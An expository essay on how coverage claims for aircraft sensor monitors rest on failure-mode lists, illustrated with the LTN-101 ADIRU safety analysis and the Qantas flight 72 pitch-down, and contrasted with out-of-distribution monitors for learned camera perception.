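# Failure-mode lists as evidence for sensor monitors, and what learned perception has instead

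## What does it mean to say that a monitor covers its failures?

A sensor monitor is a check that rejects a sensor's data when the data look wrong. Aircraft have many of them because flight computers act on readings that no human inspects, and a wrong reading marked as valid can do more harm than a missing one. Engineers justify a monitor by claiming that it catches a certain share of the failures that occur, which is called its coverage. They base this claim on a written list of the ways the sensor can fail. Neural networks that interpret camera or lidar images also have monitors, but no comparable list. Whether engineers can support a coverage claim without such a list depends on what the claim consists of.

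### One signal and its failures

The angle of attack is the angle between a wing and the oncoming air. If it grows too large, the wing stalls. Many aircraft measure it with a small vane on the fuselage that turns with the airflow. The vane's signal goes to an air data inertial reference unit (ADIRU), which computes airspeed, altitude, angle of attack, attitude and position and sends them to other aircraft systems.

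The signal is a single number that changes over time. Call the true angle X and the reported angle Y. A failure mode is a distinct way a component or its output goes wrong, and a few equations describe the common ones for a signal this simple. Balaban, Saxena and colleagues give these equations in *Modeling, Detection, and Disambiguation of Sensor Faults for Aerospace Applications* for sensors of temperature, vibration, position and similar quantities. They did not cover vanes, but equations of the same form apply to them.

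| Failure mode | What the sensor reports | Check that can catch it | How it can escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck | Y = C + noise, with C constant | Comparison with a second vane | The aircraft holds a steady angle close to C |
| Biased | Y = X + β + noise, with β constant | Comparison | β is smaller than the tolerance |
| Drifting | Y = X + β(t) + noise | Comparison | β(t) grows slowly and stays within tolerance for hours |
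| Erratic | Noise in place of the signal, or a fault that comes and goes | Rate test | The swings are small, or stop before the monitor confirms them |

A range test rejects values that the vane cannot correctly report, a rate test rejects changes too fast for any aircraft, and a comparison test rejects a vane that disagrees with its neighbour by more than a set tolerance. Each test has a threshold. Johnson, Ghoshal and colleagues point out in *Fault Management Metrics*, a paper on how to measure the worth of such checks on NASA's launch vehicles, that a threshold closer to normal behaviour catches more failures but also raises more false alarms. If a failure passes every test, it goes undetected and the wrong data is marked as valid.

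The table is short because it lists effects and leaves out causes. Balaban and colleagues note that a corroded thermocouple junction can produce a bias, a scaling error (Y = a(t) × X, also on their list) or an intermittent signal, and that several other defects produce the same outputs. A monitor can therefore catch a bias without identifying its cause. Grouping failures by effect can shorten the list considerably. For NASA's Space Launch System rocket, Johnson and colleagues report more than 16,000 identified failure modes, which reduce to about 1,300 scenarios that can end the mission, and then to more than 100 cases that need separate analysis.

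Engineers compile such lists with two standard tools. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works from the bottom up, listing in a table each part's failure modes, their effects, how the system detects them and how often they occur. Fault tree analysis (FTA) works from the top down, starting from one unwanted event and drawing the combinations of failures that could produce it. Bobbio (1990), in *Dependability analysis of fault-tolerant systems*, describes the usual method as using Boolean algebra to express the unwanted event in terms of basic events, then calculating its probability from theirs.

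### An image with nothing broken

Now put a camera in the nose of the aircraft and a neural network behind it. The network has learned from many thousands of labelled approach photographs to mark the four corners of the runway, and other software computes the aircraft's position from the corners. This is learned perception: a model trained on data that turns camera or lidar input into objects, positions or classes. (A lidar measures distances with laser pulses and delivers a point cloud, a set of points in three dimensions.)

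One evening, when the sun is low and the tarmac is wet, the network places the far end of the runway in the middle of a streak of glare. The camera is working to specification, with every pixel in range and none stuck. A second camera of the same type would send nearly the same picture, so a test comparing the two images would also pass. The fault is a mismatch between this scene and the photographs the network was trained on.

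A difference between the inputs a model meets in use and those it was trained on is a distribution shift. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, sort the threats to such a model by what has changed:

- The picture can degrade while its content stays familiar, through a failing sensor or through fog, snow or darkness.
- Familiar objects can look unfamiliar, as when a pedestrian detector trained in summer meets people in winter clothes.
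- An object can belong to no class the model has, like a dog crossing the road in front of a network whose training set had no class for dogs.
- Someone can alter the scene on purpose, for instance by painting false lines on a road.

They add errors on ordinary inputs, where the model is wrong even though nothing has shifted. Only the failing sensor in the first group resembles anything in the vane's table. The rest are broad categories, each containing an open-ended set of scenes.

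The usual monitor for this situation is an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector, which scores how much an input differs from the training data and flags the input if the score exceeds a threshold. Using the network's own confidence score would be simpler, but Ferreira and colleagues warn that networks can be wrong with high confidence. A developer also cannot test every scene in the operating domain (the written set of conditions in which the system is meant to be used), because images have too many dimensions.

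An OOD detector flags unusual inputs as a proxy for errors. Ferreira and colleagues stress that some unusual inputs are harmless and some ordinary ones are dangerous. If the network marks a runway correctly in unusual evening light, for example, it has not failed. They therefore want developers to judge these monitors by how well they catch wrong predictions, and a coverage claim must use the same standard. In the runway example, a failure is a wrong runway position, and the detector covers that failure if it raises an alarm when the position is wrong.

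### Coverage is a conditional probability

The term "coverage" comes from early work on computers that repair themselves. Bouricius, Carter and Schneider, at IBM, studied machines that switched in a spare module when a working one failed. In 1969 they summarized the quality of the whole recovery process in one number, the coverage factor. Bobbio gives their definition as the probability of surviving a failure without irreparable damage, and credits them with showing how strongly this number affects the machine's reliability.

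Detection is the first of several steps in recovery. The narrower quantity that matters for a monitor is detection coverage, the probability that the monitor catches a failure, given that a failure of the stated kinds has occurred. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis et al., 2004) defines coverage with respect to a class of faults, such as single errors or stuck-at faults. The statement "This monitor has 98.5% coverage" is therefore incomplete without the class of faults.

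For a list of failure modes the number is a weighted average. Suppose, with figures invented for the purpose, that half of a vane's failures are of the stuck kind and the monitor catches 99% of those. Drifts make up 20% of failures and the monitor catches 96% of them, biases make up 10% and it catches 98%, and the remaining 20% are erratic and it catches them all. Then

c_listed = 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.96 + 0.1 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 1.00 = 0.985.

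Coverage depends on the weights as much as on the catch rates. A monitor that missed every bias would still reach 0.887 in this invented mix because biases are rare in it. The same monitor would do much worse on a sensor prone to bias.

Engineers can measure c_listed by fault injection, which means deliberately causing or simulating the failures and counting how many the monitor catches. *Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems* (Arlat, Costes and colleagues, 1993) treats the result as a function of time, C(t), the probability that the mechanism has responded within a time t of the fault. C(t) may level off below 1 even with unlimited time. For a slow drift, coverage can depend on the deadline, since a comparison test that needs three hours to detect the drift does not cover it on a two-hour flight.

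Arlat and colleagues write that fault injection exercises the mechanisms with the faults "that they are intended to tolerate". Somebody has to choose those faults first, and no number of trials will reveal the ones that person left out.

### The chance that the list is right

In 1992 David Powell, of the French laboratory LAAS-CNRS, gave this gap a name: assumption coverage, the probability that an assumption about how components fail is true of the real system. Powell (2004), in *Matching Distributed System Models to Reality*, restates the idea in one line. For an assumption X,

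Pr(property holds in the real system) = Pr(property holds, given X) × Pr(X is true of the real system) + ε.

The small term ε accounts for cases in which the assumption fails but the property still holds. If ε is negligible, dependability cannot exceed assumption coverage, however good the design. In their taxonomy, Avizienis and colleagues likewise distinguish between shortfalls that arise when a mechanism mishandles the faults it was built for and those that arise when the faults in service differ from the assumed ones. The faults may differ because a component fails in an unforeseen way or because failures that the designers assumed were independent occur together.

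For a monitor, X is the statement "this failure is of a kind on the list". Let p be the probability that it is true when a failure occurs. This is list completeness. Let c_unlisted be the probability that the monitor catches a failure of some other kind. Every failure is either on the list or off it, so the two cases add up:

total coverage = p × c_listed + (1 − p) × c_unlisted.

The second term gives Powell's ε explicitly. It is seldom zero for a vane, because a rate test will catch any fault that makes the signal jump, whether or not anyone foresaw it. Take c_listed = 0.985 from above and set c_unlisted = 0.3, which is also invented. The total is then 0.984 with p = 0.999 and 0.917 with p = 0.9.

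| | p = 0.999 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Total coverage | 0.984 | 0.917 |
| Share of missed failures that are unlisted | 4% | 84% |
| Total coverage if the monitor caught every listed failure | 0.999 | 0.930 |

In the right-hand column, a tenth of the failures account for most of the misses. Improving the monitor until it caught every failure on the list would raise the total only from 0.917 to 0.930. A team could not tell from its test results which column described its monitor, because fault injection gives 0.985 in both.

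Evidence of how low p is in practice comes more from the record than from theory. *Murphy Was an Optimist*, a talk by the Honeywell engineer Driscoll, describes designers who dismiss a failure mode as "not credible" when it can occur far more often than the requirements allow. Avizienis and colleagues doubt that anyone can check fault assumptions precisely against reality, because doing so would take far more mastery of the technology and its future use than is generally achievable.

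Assuming less about how components fail can raise p to 1. Powell ranks assumptions by how much they permit. The assumption that a component fails only by crashing might be wrong, whereas the assumption that it may output anything at all always holds. More permissive assumptions require more hardware. To tolerate one failure, a system needs two units if they only crash and four if they may behave arbitrarily. To tolerate two failures, it needs three and seven, respectively. The extra units and the machinery to coordinate them can fail too, so Powell cautions that a more permissive model does not always yield a more dependable system. Assuming less also helps a lone monitor very little. "Any signal whatever" is a complete list of failures, but nobody can draw a representative sample from it, so c_listed cannot be measured.

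### What a missed failure does to a redundant pair

A drop from 0.984 to 0.917 might be modest in a single sensor, but it matters more in a redundant system. For example, a system might have two units, each failing at a constant rate λ, and a mission of length t that is short compared with 1/λ. The system works as long as it is using a good unit. If a monitor catches the first failure, the system switches the bad unit out and carries on. If the monitor misses it, we assume that the wrong data bring the system down.

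The system can be lost in two ways. First, one unit can fail uncaught. The pair produces failures at a rate of 2λ and a fraction 1 − c of them goes uncaught, so the probability over the mission is about 2(1 − c)λt. Second, both units can fail, one after the other, with a probability of about (λt)² when c is close to 1. Since λt is small, its square is much smaller, and the first probability dominates unless c is very close to 1.

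Powell illustrates the effect with a mean time to failure of five years and a ten-hour mission, which makes λt about 0.00023. A single unit fails with that probability. The coverage figures from the example then give:

| Total coverage c | Probability of losing the pair | Improvement over one unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (perfect) | 0.00000005 | about 4,400 times |
| 0.984 | 0.000007 | about 32 times |
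| 0.917 | 0.000038 | about 6 times |

Once c drops below about 0.9999, an uncaught failure is more likely to bring the system down than a double failure. Below 0.5, the second unit makes the system less reliable, because it adds more uncaught failures than it rescues. Arlat and colleagues found that in fault-tolerant systems generally, running out of spares is usually a far smaller risk than a gap in coverage, especially on short missions. Systems that undergo repair are also vulnerable. In *The Concept of Coverage and Its Effect on the Reliability Model*, Arnold (1973) showed that even a few single faults able to defeat a duplicated system can severely degrade its reliability.

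All of this assumes that the two units fail independently. That is roughly true of two vanes on opposite sides of a fuselage, but not of two identical cameras that run copies of the same network and face the same glare on the same runway. Such cameras cannot achieve even the top row of the table.

An engineer who has to defend a value of p for the vane can cite its limited number of parts, its known physics, its single-number output and years of service records. This evidence may be weaker than it looks, but it bears on p. For the runway camera, the easy quantity to estimate is c_listed. Anyone can collect pictures with fog, snow and glare, run the detector on them and count the alarms, but that count does not measure what share of the network's future errors will come from those conditions. An OOD detector can run without a list, though it is far from obvious what anyone can guarantee about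 it without one. That leaves the question of what can stand in for p when the inputs are images or point clouds.

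## How does a list of failures justify a sensor monitor?

Aircraft manufacturers rarely publish the safety analyses behind their sensors. Much of one such analysis became public after a 2008 accident, when the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) investigated the LTN-101, an ADIRU that airlines use on the Airbus A330 and A340. ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011) describes how engineers at Airbus and the unit's manufacturer argued in the early 1990s that wrong data from these units would almost never endanger an aircraft. The engineers started with a list of parts and derived a probability per flight hour, covering signals including angle of attack.

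### The target comes from the aircraft

Airbus began with the whole aircraft and worked down. For each function of the flight control system, its engineers listed how it could fail and how serious the result would be. For angle of attack, they found four failure conditions: the flight control computers could lose the value, lose their backup sources for it, use a value that was too high, or use a value that was too low.

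A value that is too high is dangerous because the computers automatically lower the nose when the wing seems close to a stall. If the wing is not close to a stall, the aircraft pitches down in normal flight and the crew cannot counteract the command. The engineers rated this condition "hazardous", the second most severe of four grades. Airbus set a limit of one occurrence per billion flight hours, which was stricter than the regulations required for that grade.

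The manufacturer predicted that an LTN-101 would fail about once in 15,000 hours, so no single unit could meet such a limit through reliability alone. But an A330 has three of them, and Airbus set a much looser limit for each. Its specification required undetected failures of a unit's air data part, or of its inertial part, to occur less than 3 × 10⁻⁵ times per flight hour, or about once in 33,000 hours. A failure counted as undetected if it could make the unit send out-of-tolerance data without detecting the fault itself. If a unit stopped sending data altogether, the failure counted as detected, because the receiving computers can detect the missing data.

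### From parts to failure rates

The manufacturer answered the specification with an FMEA, which it issued in September 1992. The work had six steps:

1. Split each of the unit's seven modules into the smallest circuits that perform a function.
2. Find a failure rate for every part in those circuits, such as a capacitor, transistor or memory chip. The rates came from MIL-HDBK-217E, a 1986 handbook by the US Department of Defense for predicting the reliability of electronics.
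3. Divide each part's rate among its failure modes, using the manufacturer's service experience.
4. Trace the effect of each mode, first on the module and then on the whole unit.
5. Name the means of detecting it, usually one of the unit's built-in tests.
6. Add up the rates of detected and undetected failures separately.

Suppose, using invented figures, that one row covers a memory chip that fails 0.40 times per million hours. In 70% of failures the chip corrupts stored values, and in 30% it stops responding. The built-in tests detect every chip that stops responding but only 95% of those that corrupt values. The row then adds 0.40 × 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.014 failures per million hours to the undetected total and the other 0.386 to the detected total.

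For the central processor module, which controls the other modules and assembles the output messages, the real totals were 6.34 detected and 0.10 undetected failures per million flight hours. The module's detection coverage is the detected share:

6.34 / (6.34 + 0.10) = 0.9845, or about 98.5%.

(The manufacturer's figure was 98.52%, and rounding in the 0.10 can account for the difference.) The manufacturer's estimates for other parts of the unit were lower, at 96.0% for the power supply, 94.8% and 94.5% for the modules that handle the input and output of inertial and air data, and 92.1% for a module that contains some of the basic test logic. The estimate for the whole unit was 93.5%. The undetected failure rate for one air data or inertial part was 0.72 × 10⁻⁵ per flight hour, about a quarter of what Airbus allowed.

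These percentages were calculated from many small judgements that a certain fault would have a certain effect and that a certain test would detect it. They are values of c_listed, so they give no information about p, the completeness of the list.

Analysts deliberately leave some failures off a list. NASA Goddard's *Guideline for Failure Modes and Effects Analysis and Risk Assessment* (2024), a handbook for space missions, tells them to assume only one failure mode exists at a time and to leave out sabotage and misuse. It also classes any mode with a probability of 0.1% or less as not credible. Over a three-year mission, 0.1% corresponds to about 4 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. That may be a sensible cut-off for a science satellite, but it is forty times the limit Airbus had set for the false pitch-down. The acceptable cut-off depends on the claim the list has to support.

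### Ten ways for an output to be wrong

An engineer designing the receiving computer cares more about what data it receives than about which capacitor failed. Airbus therefore also had the manufacturer analyse the unit in terms of its outputs, using ten failure conditions.

| Failure condition | What the receiving computer gets |
|---|---|
| Loss of transmission | Nothing, on one or more output lines |
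| Oscillatory | Repeated swings around a central value, large enough to be out of tolerance |
| Gain error | The true value multiplied by a wrong factor |
| Transport delay error | Data that arrive late |
| Frozen output | The previous value, over and over |
| Limited error | A wrong value that is still within the defined range |
| Limited drift | A departure from the true value, slower than a set rate |
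| Large error | A wrong value outside the defined range |
| Large drift | A departure from the true value, faster than a set rate |
| Indeterminate output | Any value at all |

The manufacturer estimated detected and undetected failure rates for each condition on 53 output parameters, 530 combinations in all. For example, it calculated 8.72 detected and 0.11 undetected failures per million flight hours for an indeterminate angle of attack.

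The manufacturer noted that many of the conditions overlap. It described the tenth as a combination of the others, except loss of transmission, plus extra factors such as "indeterminate processing faults". This catch-all makes the list of output conditions complete by definition, much like Powell's assumption that a component may output anything. But the manufacturer derived the rates from the FMEA and its knowledge of the design, so a fault mechanism missing from both would count as "indeterminate" but add nothing to the 0.11.

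### What each check can and cannot catch

The unit's built-in tests included checks of its memory, processor, power supply and output lines. It mostly ran range tests on the flight data themselves. For example, it would not report a groundspeed above 1,000 knots. The ATSB found no other test of whether an outgoing value was reasonable, and Airbus had not asked for one.

Some tests covered less than their names suggest. In the "wraparound" test, the unit sent a dummy pattern of ones and zeros down each output line and read it back. This showed that the transmitter worked, but not that the processor had put the right number into a real message.

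The flight control computers did most of the checking of angle of attack. They compared the values from the three units twenty-five times a second. If one differed from the middle value by more than a threshold for over a second, the computers ignored that unit's air data for the rest of the flight. To protect against errors too short for this test, they also limited how fast the value they used could change, and they held the last good value for 1.2 seconds when one of the two units they were averaging differed too much from the middle value.

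Five general kinds of check are available for a signal like this, and each has failure conditions that it misses.

| Check | Question it answers | Can catch | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | Is this value possible? | Large error; a drift once it leaves the range | Limited error; output frozen at a plausible value |
| Rate | Could the aircraft change this fast? | A sudden jump; fast oscillation | Slow drift; a steady error after the first jump; frozen output |
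| Frozen-value | Has the signal stopped varying? | Frozen output | Any wrong value that still varies |
| Comparison | Do the units agree? | Error, drift, wrong gain or freezing in one unit, once it exceeds the tolerance | Errors within the tolerance or too brief to confirm; two units that are wrong in the same way |
| Model-based | Does the value fit other measurements? | Error or drift, even if every vane shares it | Errors smaller than the model's own; situations in which the model does not hold |

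Two of the ten conditions fit the table badly. Loss of transmission needs only a timer that detects when messages stop. None of the five checks can detect a delay in steady flight, because the old and current values are the same. The delay causes an error only when the aircraft manoeuvres.

A frozen-value check can also raise false alarms, because a healthy vane hardly moves in smooth air. The designer has to decide how long a signal may stay still before the monitor rejects it, and a longer wait means the computers use a frozen value for longer.

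The LTN-101 had one model-based check for angle of attack. In straight and level flight, the angle of attack should match the angle at which the nose points above the horizon. The vane measures the angle of attack, while the nose angle comes from gyroscopes and accelerometers, which a vane fault should not affect. At Mach 0.75 or above, a difference of 0.6° or more produced a message for maintenance staff but no warning for the crew. The unit could run the check only in level flight and with healthy inertial data.

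Balaban and colleagues use the same idea to distinguish a faulty sensor from a faulty machine. A jammed ball screw raises both temperature and vibration, whereas a biased thermocouple raises only the temperature reading. They caution that model errors can limit how well such checks work.

A test flight during the aircraft's development exposed a weakness of comparison checks. One of the three vanes is on the left of the fuselage, and the other two are close together on the right. In a sideslip, when the aircraft moves partly sideways through the air, the two right-hand vanes can agree and still be wrong. On an A340 test flight in December 1991, both right-hand values were temporarily incorrect, and the computers rejected the correct value from the left. Both right-hand vanes were measuring the disturbed air at that spot, and neither had an internal fault. Airbus then redesigned the algorithm.

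### Two units wrong at once

In the final design, one wrong unit was supposed to be harmless because the other two would outvote it. Airbus's engineers found only one scenario that could still produce the false pitch-down, in which two units sent wrong angles of attack at the same time. If the two errors were similar, the computers would reject the correct unit and use the wrong pair.

A fault tree for the pitch-down joins the wrong outputs of two units with an AND gate, which means both must occur together to cause the pitch-down. An FMEA considers one failure at a time, so it cannot assess this combination, but it does supply the probabilities for the bottom of the tree. Using the unit manufacturers' FMEAs, Airbus assessed the probability of the combination at less than 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

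A simple product shows how such a small number can arise. It is an illustration and not Airbus's calculation. Assume a one-hour exposure and three units that fail independently, and let q = 0.72 × 10⁻⁵ be the probability that any one of them fails undetected in that hour. Three units form three possible pairs, so

3 × q² = 3 × (0.72 × 10⁻⁵)² ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰.

This is about a sixth of the limit. It probably overstates the danger, since q includes undetected failures that don't affect the angle-of-attack reading, and two wrong values must also be close to each other to outvote the third. Because q is squared, the probability would quadruple if the built-in tests missed twice as many failures.

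The result is even more sensitive to the two assumptions. If a wrong unit could go unnoticed for a whole ten-hour flight, the average probability per flight hour would be ten times as high, at 1.6 × 10⁻⁹, which is over the limit. Independence matters more. If one undetected failure in a thousand came with a matching failure in a second unit because of a shared cause, such pairs would occur about 10⁻⁸ times per hour, nearly seventy times as often as independent pairs.

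*Abort Trigger False Positive and False Negative Analysis Methodology*, by Melcher, Cruz and colleagues, gives a larger example from NASA's work on launch vehicles. The system it describes signals a rocket's crew to escape when the pressure in a propellant tank falls too low. It has four pressure sensors, two sets of sensor electronics and three flight computers. The paper uses partly fictitious failure rates to avoid disclosing real ones.

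Melcher and colleagues also begin with a list of failure modes for each component. A pressure sensor can short-circuit, lose its output, crack or degrade. A short circuit or lost output sends the reading to zero, but a cracked or degraded sensor could report almost anything, and these last two modes make up three-quarters of the sensor's failure rate. They therefore count each of these failures towards both false alarms and missed alarms. For false alarms, they assume the reading falls to zero, which suggests low pressure. For missed alarms, they assume it rises to full scale, which hides low pressure. This gives an upper bound on both without their having to know what a cracked or degraded sensor would report.

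In their example, a sensor has a 7 × 10⁻⁶ probability of failing towards zero during a ten-minute flight. The system needs two good sensors out of four, so it can lose two and still work. If the sensors failed independently, the probability of losing three or more would be about 4 × (7 × 10⁻⁶)³, or 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁵. They also include failures with a shared cause, using published estimates of how often redundant parts fail together. Their figures for losing three or four sensors add up to about 7.5 × 10⁻⁸, more than 50 million times the independent figure. In their results, all the leading contributors to a false or missed abort are shared failures.

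They then added a monitor that discards readings near zero or full scale. It reduced none of the leading contributors to a false abort and added a new one, shared failures of the monitor's own software. They had no failure rate for this software and assumed one that they considered very conservative, so the size of the new contribution means little. The lack of any reduction in the other contributors is more informative. A range test helps when one sensor fails on its own, but this system had so much redundancy that such failures were already a negligible part of the risk.

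### Checking coverage by injecting faults

The coverage figures in an FMEA are predictions, which engineers test by fault injection. Airbus did something similar for the receiving computers. Before building them, it simulated the complete flight control system so that engineers could set any of several hundred inputs, including airspeed and altitude from the ADIRUs, and watch the effects. Later it tested the real computers on benches and on an "iron bird", a ground rig with the aircraft's systems installed and running. Airbus told the ATSB that testing every type and combination of inputs was not practical.

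Balaban and colleagues tested a monitor with a planned set of faults on an electromechanical actuator, a motor-driven device that moves parts such as control surfaces. The actuator had temperature, vibration, current and position sensors. Recordings of real sensor faults are scarce, and it is hard to make a sensor fail in a chosen way, so they recorded data from the actuator and then altered it. They added bias and drift to a temperature signal, multiplied one vibration signal by a wrong factor, and replaced another with zeros to imitate a dropout. They also had recordings of two real mechanical faults, a jam and a damaged screw surface.

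Six faults under eight operating conditions gave 48 test sequences, each with 90 seconds of healthy data followed by 90 seconds of faulty data. The monitor was a small neural network that used nine quantities calculated from the signals. It classified the signals into seven categories: healthy, two mechanical faults, and four sensor faults. The team trained 30 of these networks separately on recordings made under a light load, tested them under a load about twice as heavy, and averaged the results.

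Across all faults combined, the network missed at most about 4% of faulty cases and raised a false alarm in at most about 5% of healthy ones. Identifying the fault was harder. The share of faults it detected but could not identify reached 16% when the injected drift was slow, 18% when the bias was small and 29% when the scaling factor was close to 1.

The 4% figure covers a good deal of variation. For small biases alone, Balaban and colleagues report a high rate of missed faults, because a slightly biased signal looks almost the same as a healthy one. A monitor's coverage of "bias" therefore depends on how large biases tend to be in service. Suppose a monitor catches 99% of large biases and 40% of small ones. Its coverage is 93% if one bias in ten is small and 70% if half of them are. The bias sizes the team found in the literature ranged from 1.2% to 60% of the normal value, with a median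 of 20%, but few publications reported any. A tester who injects mostly large faults will get a favorable result even if the experiment is done correctly.

The study also left out intermittent faults, which come and go, although they are one of the team's own fault categories. The team describes them as the most difficult kind to track and a cause of many problems in real systems. The classifier had no output for intermittent faults, and none of the 48 sequences contained one. The team proposed them for future work.

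### Why anyone believes the list

Engineers have four reasons to trust a list like the one for the LTN-101, and they are not equally good.

The first reason is that the parts are few enough to list. A vane has a handful, and even an ADIRU has a fixed set of components shown on its drawings, so an analyst can go through them one by one and know when the work is finished. This reason is weaker for the ADIRU than for the vane, because the manufacturer's FMEA covered only hardware failures even though software carried out or controlled almost all of the unit's tasks.

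The second reason is that sensors mostly fail through known physics. Engineers have studied for decades how corrosion, fatigue, overheating and loose contacts affect sensors, and Balaban and colleagues could write down causes and effects for eight types of sensor. New causes do turn up. Airbus had no specific requirement for equipment to withstand single event upsets, in which a high-energy particle from the atmosphere flips a stored bit, when it developed the A330. After the accident, the unit's manufacturer added these upsets to its analysis. The predicted time between failures fell from 15,212 to 11,948 hours, but the rate of undetected failures stayed the same, because the built-in tests were expected to catch every relevant failure already in the FMEA. The unit still met all its safety objectives, though some only narrowly.

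A list of effects can often cover a new cause in this way, but the reasoning is partly circular. The manufacturer looked for the new cause's effects among those already listed and did not consider other kinds of particle strike, such as those that change several bits at once.

Service experience supports the predicted total failure rate. By April 2010, LTN-101 units had run for more than 128 million hours. On A330s and A340s, the average time between confirmed failures was about 11,500 hours in 2004 and 19,600 hours in 2008, on either side of the prediction. Service experience is much weaker evidence for the predicted rate of undetected failures, which matter most here. At 0.72 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, 128 million hours should have produced roughly 900 undetected failures, but Airbus could not tell the ATSB the real rate. An undetected failure enters the records only if someone notices strange behaviour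 and reports it.

Even when a fault was detected, the manufacturer learned of it only if an airline sent the unit back. One operator recorded 116 ADIRU fault messages between 2003 and 2008, excluding the events connected with the accident investigation. It removed the unit after 24 of them, and the manufacturer confirmed a lasting fault in 12. Field returns can therefore correct the weights of failure modes that leave permanent damage, but a fault that disappears when the unit restarts may never be counted.

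The last reason is that the output is a single number. It can be missing, late, constant, offset, scaled, drifting or noisy, and it is hard to think of many other ways for it to be wrong. Airbus's list for an ADIRU largely agrees with the one Balaban and colleagues compiled for thermocouples and vibration sensors. A single number is also easy to compare with another measurement of the same quantity, so a comparison check, like a rate test, can catch failures that nobody listed, as long as the error is large, stays within one unit and lasts long enough for the computers to confirm it.

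## How complete have the classical lists proved?

On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when one of its three air data inertial reference units began sending intermittent false values, or spikes, to the flight control computers. The spikes were large, but each lasted less than a second, which was too short for the computers to confirm the error and reject the unit. Two minutes after the spikes began, the computers pitched the nose down. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau found that the command lasted less than two seconds but threw almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling. The pitch-down injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew. A second, weaker one followed within three minutes.

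Airbus had assessed this false pitch-down at less than one occurrence per billion flight hours, reasoning that it would take two faulty units. On this flight, one unit was faulty and the other two worked normally throughout.

### How a false angle got through

When unit 1 or unit 2, whose average the computers normally used, strayed too far from the middle value, two timers started together: one second for rejecting the unit and 1.2 seconds for holding the last good value. The ATSB describes how this handled three simple faults in unit 1:

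- **Step change.** The value jumps and stays wrong. The computers hold the old value, reject unit 1 after one second, and average units 2 and 3 once the 1.2 seconds are over. A jump too small to start the timers leaves a constant but very minor error.
- **Runaway.** The value climbs steadily and pulls the average slightly with it until it crosses the threshold. From then on the computers treat it like a step change.
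- **Single spike.** The value jumps and returns within a second. The computers hold the old value for 1.2 seconds and then go back to averaging units 1 and 2, which are both correct again. More spikes during the 1.2 seconds have no effect, because the computers are not using current values.

The weakness came when the 1.2-second holding period ended. Airbus considered this the longest the aircraft could fly on a remembered value while manoeuvring, so its designers made the computers take a fresh value before starting another. For that one sample, the computers did not limit the rate of change or check whether unit 1 had strayed from the middle value. Only the one-second test still ran, and a new spike had not yet lasted long enough to fail it.

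Airbus reproduced the first pitch-down in a simulator with two spikes from unit 1:

| Time from start of first spike | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Angle the computers use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | about 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3°, the average |
| 0 s | spike | 2.3° | 2.3°, from memory |
| Less than 1 s | normal again | 2.3° | 2.3°, from memory |
| 1.2 s | 50.6° | 2.3° | 26°, the new average |
| 1.2 to 1.6 s | 50.6° | 2.3° | 26° |
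| After 1.6 s | normal again | 2.3° | falling gradually from 26° |

The rate limit, meant to protect against sudden jumps, slowed the return to the correct angle. Two automatic functions responded to the apparent stall and together moved the elevators 10° nose-down, close to the maximum they could command. For about 1.8 seconds the pilots' controls had no effect on the aircraft's pitch.

A larger error would have done less harm, because if the average had exceeded 30°, the computers would have switched to a mode without one of these two functions and the elevators would have moved less. An engineer who tested only the largest possible spikes could therefore have underestimated the danger.

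The redundant computers did not help either. Each of the three primary computers had two channels that checked each other. Different teams had written the channels' software from the same specification, and both channels followed it and accepted the spike. Because they sampled the data at slightly different times, they disagreed for long enough to remove computer 1 from control of the elevators, but the pitch-down had already begun. Computer 2 took over and commanded the second pitch-down in the same way. Using separate programming teams can protect against coding errors, but this error was in the specification they shared.

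### Why the unit did not detect its own fault

The fault arose in the ADIRU's central processor module, which labels each outgoing value so that other computers know what it measures. The module sometimes attached the label of one quantity to the value of another. The ATSB found no evidence that any built-in test had failed to work as designed. Four of these tests could have had some bearing on the false angles of attack:

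| Test | Why it did not stop the spikes |
|---|---|
| Range test on outgoing values | It ran before the labelling step, and the false angles were within the permitted range anyway |
| Wraparound test on output lines | It checked only a dummy word. It probably noticed a brief problem on some lines, but a crew warning required three failures in a row on every air data line |
| Comparison of angle of attack with nose angle | It needed valid inertial data, which the unit had already flagged as invalid |
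| Comparison with the other two units | It ran only during take-off |

The fault in the third row corrupted both the inertial data and the air data. The unit correctly detected the inertial problem, but that detection disabled a check on the angle of attack. A test can therefore have higher coverage in isolation than it has for a fault that also affects the data the test relies on.

No entry in the manufacturer's FMEA described frequent spikes. After the accident, the manufacturer reviewed the analysis for failure modes that might explain the spikes and found none. The ATSB could not establish why the fault was missing from the FMEA, because nobody found the exact mechanism. The investigators judged software errors, hardware faults, the physical environment and electromagnetic interference unlikely causes. They had too little evidence to say whether a high-energy particle had triggered the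 fault. The two affected units passed extensive tests on the ground.

### A list that was complete in words

The ATSB considered the spikes consistent with "large error" and with "indeterminate output", the catch-all entry in the separate list of ten output conditions. In that sense the list was complete, and p was 1.

This was little use to the designers of the receiving computers. "Indeterminate" covers both a value that jumps to 50° and stays there, which the computers could handle, and one that jumps to 50° twice, 1.2 seconds apart, which they could not. A description of the harmful pattern has to include the size, duration and spacing of the spikes. Airbus's specification did not even state whether the ten conditions were permanent, transitory or intermittent, and the manufacturer's analysis did not cover repeated spikes.

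Airbus told the ATSB that its engineers knew spikes could occur on many flights, but that in its experience there were very few on any one flight. The engineers considered both runaways and spikes from a single unit, and concluded that the algorithm could tolerate any failure of one unit. The ATSB found no evidence that they had written this down as a formal assumption. The written requirement was only that the aircraft behave acceptably if one angle-of-attack value ran away.

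Testing with repeated spikes might not have exposed the flaw either. The same ADIRU had developed the same fault on the same aircraft on 12 September 2006. Over about 30 minutes it produced spurious stall warnings, which imply angle-of-attack spikes, but no effect on the flight path was reported. The computers would probably have passed a test that replayed those 30 minutes.

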